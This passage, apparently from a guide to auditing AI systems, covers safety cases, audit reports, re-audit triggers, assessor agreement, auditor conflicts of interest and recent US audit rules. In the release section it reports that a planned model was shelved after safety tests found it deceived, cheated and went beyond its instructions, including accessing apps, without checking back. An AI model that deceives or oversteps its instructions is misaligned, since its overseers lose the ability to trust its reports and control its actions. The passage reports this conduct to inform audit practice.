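Writing the argument out exposes its weak points. The second claim is false, given the result for career breaks. The third holds only for the quarter of applications that recruiters see, so it isn't enough to support the main claim. An auditor with a checklist could have ticked "human review in place" without noticing how few applications that review covers.

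Checklists, however, are quick, preserve lessons from earlier failures, and make it easier to compare systems. A safety case takes more skill to write and much more to challenge, and it can become very long. But it suits an unusual system better, because nobody has yet written the right checklist for such a system.

The main danger is that whoever writes a safety case usually wants to conclude that the system is safe. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, a British inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed the hazard. They had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

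OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, continues. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜 on the guidelines, says that a second person must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must respond. Each senior reviewer can then veto the run.

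Writing a dissenting report seems worthwhile even at a supermarket chain, where it might take someone two days. For the ranking tool, it is sensible to combine a checklist for routine matters, such as contracts and training records, with a safety case of a few pages for the main harm.

### What the report should contain

A reader who wasn't there should be able to tell what the auditor did and how far to trust it. That takes at least:

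- scope: the system, setting and harms that the auditor examined, and anything left out, with the reason
- version: the model, its instructions, the settings and the dates
- criteria: each requirement and its limit, and when the auditor fixed them
- access: what the auditor could see, and what either company refused to show
- methods: the tests, sample sizes, records and interviews
- findings: each gap, with its grade and the evidence
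- confidence: the assurance level, separately for each main conclusion if it varies
- limits: what the work couldn't show, and when the conclusion expires
- the auditee's response: corrections and objections, with the auditor's reply
- publication: who receives which version of the report

The template by Kim and colleagues covers much of this. It turns each low rating into a recommendation by quoting what the next level up requires. It has no place to record the system's version or the company's response.

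Brundage and colleagues want companies to see draft findings so that they can correct factual errors and add evidence, with their responses recorded and their influence on the conclusion limited. The board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report. The public would get a standardised summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. The company could also write its own summary if the auditor attests that it is fair. Without that attestation, a company could report only the tests its tool passed.

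A short conclusion for the ranking tool might read:

> Between 4 May and 12 June, the auditor assessed version 4.3 of the ranking tool as the chain uses it for shop-floor jobs, with a cut-off at the top quarter. The auditor had grey-box access, ran the agreed tests, sampled 60 override records and interviewed staff at both companies. In the auditor's opinion, the tool does not meet the agreed criteria. It marks down applicants with career breaks (a net loss of 9.2%, against a limit of 2%), and no other control corrects this. The auditor has reasonable assurance about this finding. The test for wrongly rejected applicants was inconclusive. The auditor did not examine the language model's training data or look for deliberate deception. The provider accepts the result but considers it major, not critical. The auditor disagrees, because affected applicants cannot discover the error. The chain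 should stop using the tool to exclude applicants until a new version passes the same test.

### Release, release with conditions, or stop

The auditor reports the conclusion, but a senior executive at the chain must decide what to do. If the findings are all minor, the chain can release the tool. If any are major, it can release the tool with conditions, each of which needs an owner, a deadline, a test and a consequence for missing the deadline. If any are critical, the chain should stop using the tool, or at least stop the use that causes the harm. For example, it could keep using the software to sort applications by shop while the provider repairs the scoring.

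A large AI developer faces several such decisions about one model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A model might be acceptable inside a sealed test environment but not on an employee's laptop.

GPT-6 Astra is an example of release with conditions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules allowed release at that level only with stronger safeguards, and the model came out the same month.

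On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

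Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. OpenAI did not let that offset the bad results, which seems right. If anything, greater independence makes deception more dangerous, because people check the work less often.

The case shows that a company can act on a bad result weeks before a planned launch. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the assessment, because the tests were OpenAI's own and outsiders have to rely on its account of them. A decision not to release a model also does not settle whether staff may use it internally, and internal use needs its own assessment.

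### When a conclusion stops holding

An audit describes a system over a few weeks, and changes to the system's configuration can soon make the audit wrong. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how people access the system. A material change to any of these would automatically suspend or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the change. Similarly, an aviation organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements has to apply to amend its certificate.

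A change can void a pass, but a failure should stand until a retest shows that the fault is gone. Otherwise the provider of the ranking tool could escape a critical finding by renaming version 4.3 as 4.4.

There is no consensus on how large a change must be to require a new audit. The triggers below are a proposal for the ranking tool. Most of them require repeating part of the audit.

| Trigger | Example | What to repeat |
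|---|---|---|
| New model version | The provider replaces 4.3 with 4.4 | Re-score a past round and the pairs of CVs; a wider audit if the results move beyond the limits |
| New setting | The cut-off moves from the top quarter to the top tenth | The impact ratio and the sample of rejected applications |
| New tool or permission | The software starts sending rejections by itself | The risk analysis, and the security and misuse tests |
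| New users | Temporary staff take over the reviews before Christmas | The trial with misranked applications, and training records |
| New group of applicants | The chain opens shops abroad and receives CVs in another language | All tests of outcomes, with new data |
| New use | Managers want to rank staff for promotion | The whole audit, starting with the risk tier |
| Incident | The tool drops the second page of every CV for nine days | The failed controls, after an investigation of the cause |
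| Time | Twelve months pass without any of these | The whole audit |

Incidents can also stop work already under way. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted one large run on 28 August 2026, under new safety and security requirements. Under its later guidelines for safety cases, according to 卜, the company should be ready to pause every affected run at once if a new problem might invalidate the argument.

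### The AI Act's "substantial modification"

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after the system goes on sale or into use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alter the purpose that the provider assessed. A deployer who makes such a change to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

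Using the ranking tool for promotions would probably qualify, because the provider assessed it only for recruitment, but a monthly update that the provider planned and documented in advance would not. This exception is reasonable because the provider can assess a known type of change once instead of every month. But it also encourages providers to describe their planned changes as broadly as possible, and no outsider has to approve the description for a hiring tool, because its provider carries out its own assessment.

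The legal trigger is also too narrow to be the only one. An update could move 200 of the 500 places in a round to different applicants and leave the tool arguably compliant, but the chain would still want to know why the places had moved.

### How often to check, and what it costs

Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to how fast things change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year. New releases and serious incidents would each prompt a review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, including settings and user behaviour, and raise an alert when a system departs from its certified state.

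This mixture of full audits and short tests costs less than a full audit after every update. Suppose a full audit of the ranking tool costs €60,000 and takes six weeks, and the provider updates the model every month. Twelve full audits would cost €720,000 a year, and each would still be unfinished when the next update arrived. One full audit and twelve short tests at €2,000 each would cost €84,000.

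The short tests will miss some faults. Suppose an update that nobody questions raises the share of rejected applicants who deserved a call from 2% to 6%. With 2,500 rejections a month, about 100 more people wrongly miss a call each month. The chain would still hold a valid certificate, and if it waits for the next annual audit, the total could reach 1,200 people.

Monitoring can shorten the delay considerably. If recruiters read 50 random rejected applications a month and raise an alarm at four or more mistakes, they have a 35% chance of noticing the change each month, so it would take them about three months on average. If they read 200 and raise an alarm at nine or more, the monthly chance is 85%. Either rule would produce a false alarm in about 2% of normal months. At four minutes per application, the larger sample takes about 13 hours of work a month, which seems manageable for a large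 chain.

OpenAI's new continuous monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Alerts also take up people's time. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to every change.

Kim and colleagues suggest that if a company can afford only one thorough assessment, it may be most useful at the very beginning, when problems are cheaper to fix and the people who made the decisions are still there. That is good advice for someone deciding whether to build a tool. The supermarket chain already uses one, so it would benefit more from a modest audit with monthly checks than from an excellent one-off audit.

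## Whether two assessors reach the same result

The ranking tool's auditor graded the finding on career breaks as critical, while the provider considered it major. The provider benefits from the lower grade, but a second independent auditor might have chosen it too. Whether the supermarket chain has to stop using the tool would then depend partly on which auditor it hired.

An assessment is repeatable if the same team gets the same result when it assesses the same system again, and reproducible if a different team gets that result by following the same procedure. Brundage and colleagues use a related term, inter-rater reliability, for how consistently different auditors reach the same conclusions from the same evidence. This kind of agreement is easier to achieve than reproducibility, because two teams working separately would interview different recruiters and pick different records. Studies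 of agreement usually give every assessor the same evidence, so they probably overstate how well two complete audits would match.

Agreement also doesn't make a result correct. *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* (2026), a paper on using AI to audit websites, points out that a fixed procedure can make the same mistake every time. Two auditors who check only that the ranking tool has an override button will both wrongly pass it.

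### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two assessors sort the same 100 AI systems into "high-risk" and "not high-risk". Each calls 30 of them high-risk, and they agree on 80.

| | Second assessor: high-risk | Second assessor: not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: high-risk | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First assessor: not high-risk | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Agreement of 80% sounds good, but two people who picked 30 systems each at random would often agree too. Both would say "high-risk" about 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and "not high-risk" about 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), which makes 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 42% the assessors achieved. With p_o for observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance:

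$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Values from 0.61 are commonly described as "substantial" agreement, and these two assessors fall short of that. Of the 40 systems that at least one of them called high-risk, both called only 20 high-risk.

Kappa can be low even when assessors mostly agree, if nearly all their answers are the same. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), five experts checked facts that software had extracted from the documentation of two AI systems. They answered "yes, this is right" 62 times out of 72. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can handle more than two assessors and graded scales, was −0.03. When almost all the answers are yes, the agreement expected by chance is already very high, and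 a few scattered noes determine the value. It is safer to report the raw counts as well.

### Agreement on the tier

The same five experts all classified a hiring tool as high-risk, which is reassuring for the supermarket chain. Their agreement is not surprising, since the AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, but other systems are harder to classify.

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, gave 78 employees of a large company a web tool that turns the Act's tiering rules into a series of questions. The researchers watched 11 of them use it and logged the clicks of the other 67. Some people misclassified their systems because they answered the questions on prohibited practices based on possible misuse rather than intended use. An auditor who has just finished listing the foreseeable misuses of the ranking tool could easily make the same mistake.

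Participants also struggled with the definition of "AI system" and with "safety component", which has a different meaning in EU machinery law. Twenty-one of the 67 participants reported trouble with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question about whether EU product law requires an outside assessment, because the answer depends on the details of 20 separate laws.

Participants opened definitions and worked examples more often than any other help, while links to the legal text were the least useful. Only six of the 67 clicked to see an expert's contact details, although participants rated access to an expert highest in the survey afterwards. These results show what people looked for and liked, but the study didn't measure whether the help made their answers more accurate. Participants also brought their own systems, so the study can't show whether two people would have put the same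 system in the same tier.

The wording of a question can determine a system's risk tier. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman et al., 2026) examined 12 online checkers. One treated any real-time biometric identification as prohibited, while another had a question specifically about law enforcement in public places, which is much closer to what the Act bans. Two people answering honestly could therefore get different tiers for the same system by using different checkers.

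One of the checkers, a chatbot, didn't give repeatable results. It classified the same system as prohibited using GPT-4o and as high-risk using GPT-5. Tao and colleagues also show a conversation in which a checker changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. Newer models may be more consistent, but an assessor who uses one should still record its version and save its first answer.

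The German initiative appliedAI, which promotes the use of AI in companies, classified 106 business systems under the draft AI Act in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (March 2023). It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% low-risk, and one system was possibly prohibited. It could not clearly classify the other 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anything from 18% to 58%. Undefined terms and thin descriptions of the systems caused much of the uncertainty. appliedAI raised the question of whether different people would assign the same tiers, but didn't test it.

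appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* provides a later estimate for Germany, based on the final law. It covers 628 startups and gives each the tier of its riskiest product. It left 69 unclassified, or 11%, and rated 25.4% of the other 559 as high-risk. The high-risk share of all 628 is between 23% and 34%, depending on where the 69 belong. The two studies looked at different systems and used different methods, so the fall from 40% to 11% does not show that the rules have become clearer.

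In the later study, five language models voted on each product and two people then checked the result. The final labels matched the models' labels for 89.6% of startups, but the reviewers saw the models' label before they decided, so this figure doesn't measure agreement between independent assessors. The models labelled 197 startups high-risk. The reviewers moved 55 of these to a lower tier and moved no startups up into the high-risk tier. The models may have missed no high-risk startups, or the reviewers may have had little reason to look hard at those the models hadn't labelled high-risk.

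### Agreement on requirements and scores

Assessors who agree on a tier still have to interpret the requirements and score the evidence. Researchers have measured agreement on these tasks more directly.

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, September 2026) reports how four raters sorted 87 of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems by whether each mainly addressed an AI risk, a process or a document. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.69. Agreement was highest for documents (0.73) and lowest for AI risks (0.61), which take the most judgement to recognise. Kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83.

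The raters first practised on 21 of the requirements, discussing their differences and rewriting the instructions until agreement was good enough. Those 21 then counted towards the final result. The raters also had similar jobs at the same institution, and Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues acknowledge that agreement in such a group is a sign of consistency, not necessarily of correctness. The raters were sorting legal text, so the study can't show whether they would agree about a real AI system.

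*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) came closer to an audit. An AI model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional systems, including hiring tools. Six people with legal training scored the excerpts, three to each, from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply with one article of the Act. Alpha was 0.65, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two scorers, one of whom scored 0.9 points low and the other 0.6 points high. Without them, alpha would have been 0.79. One document about credit scoring got a 1, a 5 and a 5, so a company that relied on a single assessor could have received either score.

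*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, October 2026) reports a test in which two assessors scored 15 security controls in each of two open-source AI projects, using a scale from 0 to 3 and the same frozen files. They gave the same score in 60% of the 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7%.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks because, on a four-level scale, two people who handed out the same mix of scores at random would be within one level about 68% of the time. Kappa was only 0.41 for exact agreement. It rises to 0.58 or 0.73 if near misses get partial credit, depending on how much, so readers need to know which version of kappa a report uses.

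In 9 of the 18 exact matches, both assessors had found no evidence of the control. When at least one of them found something, they gave the same score in only 9 of 21 cases. Seven of the 12 disagreements were between a zero and a higher score, and under Huang and colleagues' rules, a zero for an essential defence gives an attack the highest feasibility rating. They nonetheless argue that differences of one level are unlikely to change the results much. With only 30 cases, the 95% interval for exact agreement is wide, from about 42% to 75%. The study also covered only controls that leave traces in public code, which excludes most of what an auditor would check at the supermarket chain.

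Assessors can agree more closely on simpler tasks. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers with a background in AI research scored how reports on AI models covered several kinds of social impact. Of 390 items that two people scored separately, 85% got identical scores and 96% got scores within one point of each other. Assessors probably agree more easily on what a report contains than on whether a control is strong.

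Two assessors can agree on almost every rating and still reach different conclusions. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, one "Lagging" among 82 ratings decides the overall grade. If each assessor had a 1% chance of giving "Lagging" by mistake on each rating, their overall grades would differ about half the time.

### What raises agreement

A decision tree makes assessors answer the same questions in the same order. It helps only if they understand the questions the same way, so each question needs defined terms and examples. The most useful examples are pairs of similar systems that fall close to the boundary between risk tiers, one on each side. For instance, appliedAI Institute for Europe suggests that software for planning shifts might be low-risk if it uses predicted customer numbers, but could easily become high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics.

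An anchored scale ties each score to something the assessor can see. Huang and colleagues used one, and their assessors disagreed mostly where a document described a practice but no separate file proved that it happened. For example, a project's documentation might mention security scans without any sign that software ran them automatically. The anchors therefore need to say what counts as proof. For the supervisor's weekly review of overrides at the supermarket chain, they might be:

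| Score | What the auditor must see |
|---|---|
| 0 | No written procedure |
| 1 | A written procedure, but on-time reviews for fewer than 45 of the past 52 weeks |
| 2 | A written procedure and on-time reviews for at least 45 weeks |
| 3 | The same as for 2, plus a recorded response to every problem the supervisor found |

The supervisor who cleared eleven weeks of overrides in one afternoon would get a 1 from any auditor who could count.

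In double scoring, two assessors score the same evidence separately and then compare results. They should keep a record of their original scores, because agreement after a discussion is weak evidence that the procedure works. Huang and colleagues' assessors went back to the files when they disagreed, and kept the lower score if the evidence was still ambiguous. This is cautious when scoring the strength of a control, but when scoring the severity of a harm, the higher score is the cautious choice. If scoring everything twice is impractical, a second assessor could rescore a random fifth of the criteria, which may be enough to reveal that one assessor is unusually strict or lenient.

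Writing the rules as code removes disagreement about how to combine the scores. Huang and colleagues' software always turns the same scores into the same ratings. Huang and colleagues also proved, using a program that searches for counterexamples, that strengthening a control can never make an attack look easier. But people still supply the scores, so two assessors who score a system differently can still get different ratings.

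### The case against strict scripts

Assessors who follow a script can agree simply because it leaves out the questions that are hard to agree on. Tao and colleagues criticise fixed questionnaires for asking the same yes-or-no questions about very different systems. If the script for the ranking tool covered only the software, two assessors could agree on every answer and both miss the hourly target. Providers can also learn a script and prepare for it.

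Disagreement isn't always a fault when assessors are searching for problems. *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* cites research in which evaluators using the same method on the same interface found markedly different problems. Suppose two auditors each find 60% of the ranking tool's problems, independently of each other. Together they find 84%, but fewer than half of those problems appear on both lists. A script that made them look in the same places would increase their agreement, but the chain would learn about fewer problems.

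The best reply is to combine a fixed core with open inquiry. Every auditor scores the core criteria the same way, so the chain can compare results across tools and years. The auditor then spends perhaps a fifth of the time looking for problems the core missed, and reports each one with its evidence and a severity grade from the usual scale. A second auditor can check whether the evidence supports the grade, even if they would not have found the problem themselves.

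Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues extracted 40 sources of AI risk from the text of the AI Act. They describe the list as a starting point because the Act also requires providers to identify all other known and foreseeable risks.

Open inquiry makes the result depend more on the auditor. To limit this, a framework could let open findings lower a result but never raise it, so that an auditor who likes the provider can't use a good general impression to excuse a failed criterion. Problems that auditors keep finding this way can be added to the core at the next revision. For hiring tools, an obvious candidate would be the time recruiters have for each application.

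## Who may audit, who pays, and who checks the auditor

The provider of the ranking tool would much prefer the finding on career breaks to be rated major, not critical. If the provider chooses and pays the auditor, it can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one next year. Auditors know this, and it can affect what they write even if nobody offers a bribe.

An auditor can have much more at stake than the fee for one audit. If an audit costs €60,000 a year and auditors usually keep a client for ten years, nine more fees, or €540,000, depend on the provider's goodwill after the first audit. Selling advice to the same client increases this amount. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned about $25 million from the audit in 2000 and about $27 million from other services. Enron collapsed the following year after years of false accounting.

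Credit ratings provide some evidence that assessments depend on who pays for them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by companies plausibly had more business to lose.

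### Remedies for the conflict of interest

The table applies six common remedies to the ranking tool, with invented details.

| Remedy | How it could work | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The audit report lists all payments between the auditor and the provider in the past three years | Readers know about the conflict but not how much it affected the result |
| Rotation | The provider must change auditors every three years, so only two more fees (€120,000) are at stake after the first audit | A reputation for leniency still attracts other clients, and each new auditor has to learn the system |
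| Cooling-off period | An auditor can't join the provider, and a former employee can't audit it, for two years | There are fewer qualified people to choose from |
| Pooled payment | Providers pay into a fund, which pays auditors a fixed fee | The provider may still choose the auditor |
| Random assignment | An outside body draws the auditor by lot | A careless auditor gets as much work as a careful one |
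| Back-checks | A second team repeats a random fifth of the tests | Some judgements are hard to repeat |

The remedies work better together, because each has a gap that another can fill. Brundage and colleagues want compulsory disclosure, cooling-off periods in both directions, and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

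### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these remedies comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Under a 1996 court ruling, plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator. The rules looked strict on paper, since auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

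Plants paid an average of only about $480 for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was 473 plants, of which 233 were randomly selected for a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
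- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges that didn't compete for these audits repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

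Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, a share that fell to about 5% under the new system. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the biggest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

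Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one. This suggests that better incentives, and not just better auditors, produced the change. False reporting continued under the new system, however, with 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still falling just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. The old system already had rotation and recertification, so those two were not enough by themselves. The researchers also raised the money for the central fund, so the experiment doesn't show how companies would react if they had to pay into it.

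### How far the results apply to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. AI auditors face much the same conflict of interest, but three differences affect how well the remedies would work.

A second team can check an emissions reading with the same equipment, and some AI tests can be checked in a similar way. For example, a second team could rerun the 500 pairs of CVs on the same version of the ranking tool and should get almost the same result. But honest assessors often disagree about how strong a control is or how severe a finding is. If their pay depended on matching the back-checker, they would have a reason to guess what the back-checker would say. It would be safer to tie pay only to results that a second team can reproduce.

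Back-checks also deter cheating less when an auditor has few clients. If an auditor falsifies k reports and a second team checks each with a probability of 20%, the chance that it checks at least one is:

$$1 - 0.8^k$$

If each audit has a 20% chance of being rechecked, the chance that an auditor has at least one audit rechecked is 89% with ten clients but only 36% with two. Gujarat's pollution audits involved dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, but there are only a few leading AI developers. A supervisor of AI auditors would therefore probably have to check every audit, and assigning auditors at random would make little difference if only three firms could do the work.

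The third difference is enforcement. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or power at about 10% of the plants. A plant therefore risked a serious penalty if its auditor reported honestly, which is probably why plants polluted less. An honest report on the ranking tool will achieve less if neither a regulator nor the supermarket chain acts on it.

Hiring tools seem better suited to the Gujarat system than the largest AI developers, because there are many such tools and they do similar enough work that the same tests suit most of them. Suppose a fund pays for audits of 200 tools at €60,000 each, or €12 million a year. Repeating the main tests on 40 of those tools, chosen at random, at €10,000 each would add €400,000, or about 3%.

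### Accreditation and notified bodies

Accreditation is an assessment of whether an auditor is competent and impartial. When the ranking tool's provider seeks an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its management of AI, a certification body audits the provider. An accreditation body, usually a national one, reviews the certification body's procedures and watches some of its audits. In the EU, each country has one national accreditation body, and these bodies may not compete with one another, so a certification body can't easily choose a lenient one.

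ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets the requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. It adds AI-specific rules to the general standard for certification bodies, on matters such as auditors' knowledge of AI and the time an audit needs. The general standard bars a body from certifying a management system it recently helped design.

The supermarket chain should check whether the provider's certificate comes from an accredited body, since anyone can issue one. But accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 concerns audits of management systems, and doesn't establish that the auditors can measure whether a ranking is fair.

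Notified bodies, the outside assessors under the EU's AI Act, need approval from a national authority. They must be independent of the provider and its competitors, may not help design the systems they assess, and must have enough competent staff. But the provider usually chooses and pays the notified body, as with most European product certification.

The PIP breast implant scandal showed the danger of this arrangement. The French manufacturer filled implants with industrial silicone for years while a notified body certified its quality system. The inspectors announced their visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. European rules for medical devices now require unannounced inspections, which resemble the back-checks in Gujarat.

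The AI Act's rules for setting up notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but the system is not yet ready for wide use because national authorities are late and standards are missing. Outside assessment therefore seems unlikely to be extended to hiring tools soon.

### A supervisor for auditors

After Enron, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. It registers the firms that audit public companies, inspects their work, and can fine or bar them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US markets regulator testified in favour of compulsory auditor rotation, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress didn't adopt it.

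Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit body for AI. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want several tiers of accreditation, with endorsements for specialities, so that a firm qualified to test cybersecurity couldn't automatically audit a developer's governance.

A draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large AI developers, as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme.

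A supervisor that only reads the auditors' files could miss fraud like that found in Gujarat, where the reports looked complete and plausible. The supervisor would need the staff and access to repeat some tests. For the ranking tool, it could keep a copy of the tested version and rerun the pairs of CVs without telling the auditor which audits it had picked.

### The Illinois law

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

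The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of "large frontier developers", meaning those that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with affiliated companies, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The provider of the ranking tool is far too small to be covered.

The Act is also about catastrophic risks, meaning that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Unfair hiring is outside its scope, however many applicants it affects.

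A large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Section 10 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid misleading statements. Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, but the text limits it to Section 10, which excludes the 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents.

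The main rules for the audit are:

- Independence: neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result.
- Competence: the auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- Access: the auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.
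- Report: the auditor must describe the methods, the evidence, any material deviations from the requirements, the developer's internal controls, and the auditors' own conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.
- Publication: within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

These rules deal with the most obvious conflicts, but the developer still chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to rehire them. The Act doesn't require rotation, cooling-off periods, accreditation or back-checks. It also doesn't define "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether an auditor may sell the developer advice. It refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for accounting but not yet for AI safety.

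The auditor mostly compares the developer's conduct with a framework the developer wrote. The Act lists the topics the framework must cover, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but lets the developer set the thresholds. A developer could therefore pass the audit by faithfully following a weak framework.

Outsiders may also find the report hard to check. Developers can redact trade secrets and information that affects security, although they must generally describe and justify what they removed. DLA Piper notes that the state has no explicit right to see the unredacted report. Giving a regulator a confidential copy seems a reasonable compromise, since it would not reveal secrets to the public.

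A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit of a leading developer costs $1 million or more, so the first penalty might be no higher than the price of the audit. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the penalty.

### The White House Accord

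The largest developers may have outside auditors well before 2028. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) with President Trump. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the agreement is voluntary and includes independent audits. It had no deadlines at first.

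They met officials again on 3 December and agreed on dates. Each company will form an internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum internal standards for the companies' controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

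Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date has been set for finishing an audit. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. The auditors may also start a month before the standards for the controls they are meant to check are in place. In addition, "monitoring" model safety is not necessarily the same as auditing it.

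Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the Accord for not defining who may audit, what independence means or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could then make the same promise and get audits of very different quality. For example, a firm could help design a developer's controls and then give them a favourable report. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also calls for rules in his Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), and argues that they would protect careful auditors from being undercut.

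Both critics have a commercial interest in the matter. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and could benefit if strict entry rules kept out cheaper competitors. But their main complaint is easy to check, and the December dates don't resolve it because they cover only when to hire an auditor, not who qualifies as one.

Neither the White House nor the six companies seem to have replied directly to these critics. The administration's general position, as the vice president said when the Accord came out, is that it prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Voluntary agreements can take effect faster. The companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while Illinois gave them about eighteen, but that speed is less useful if each company can decide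 for itself what counts as an auditor.

The Accord probably can't replace the Illinois audit, because it is voluntary. The Illinois law lets a developer comply through federal rules instead, but only if those rules require independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent.

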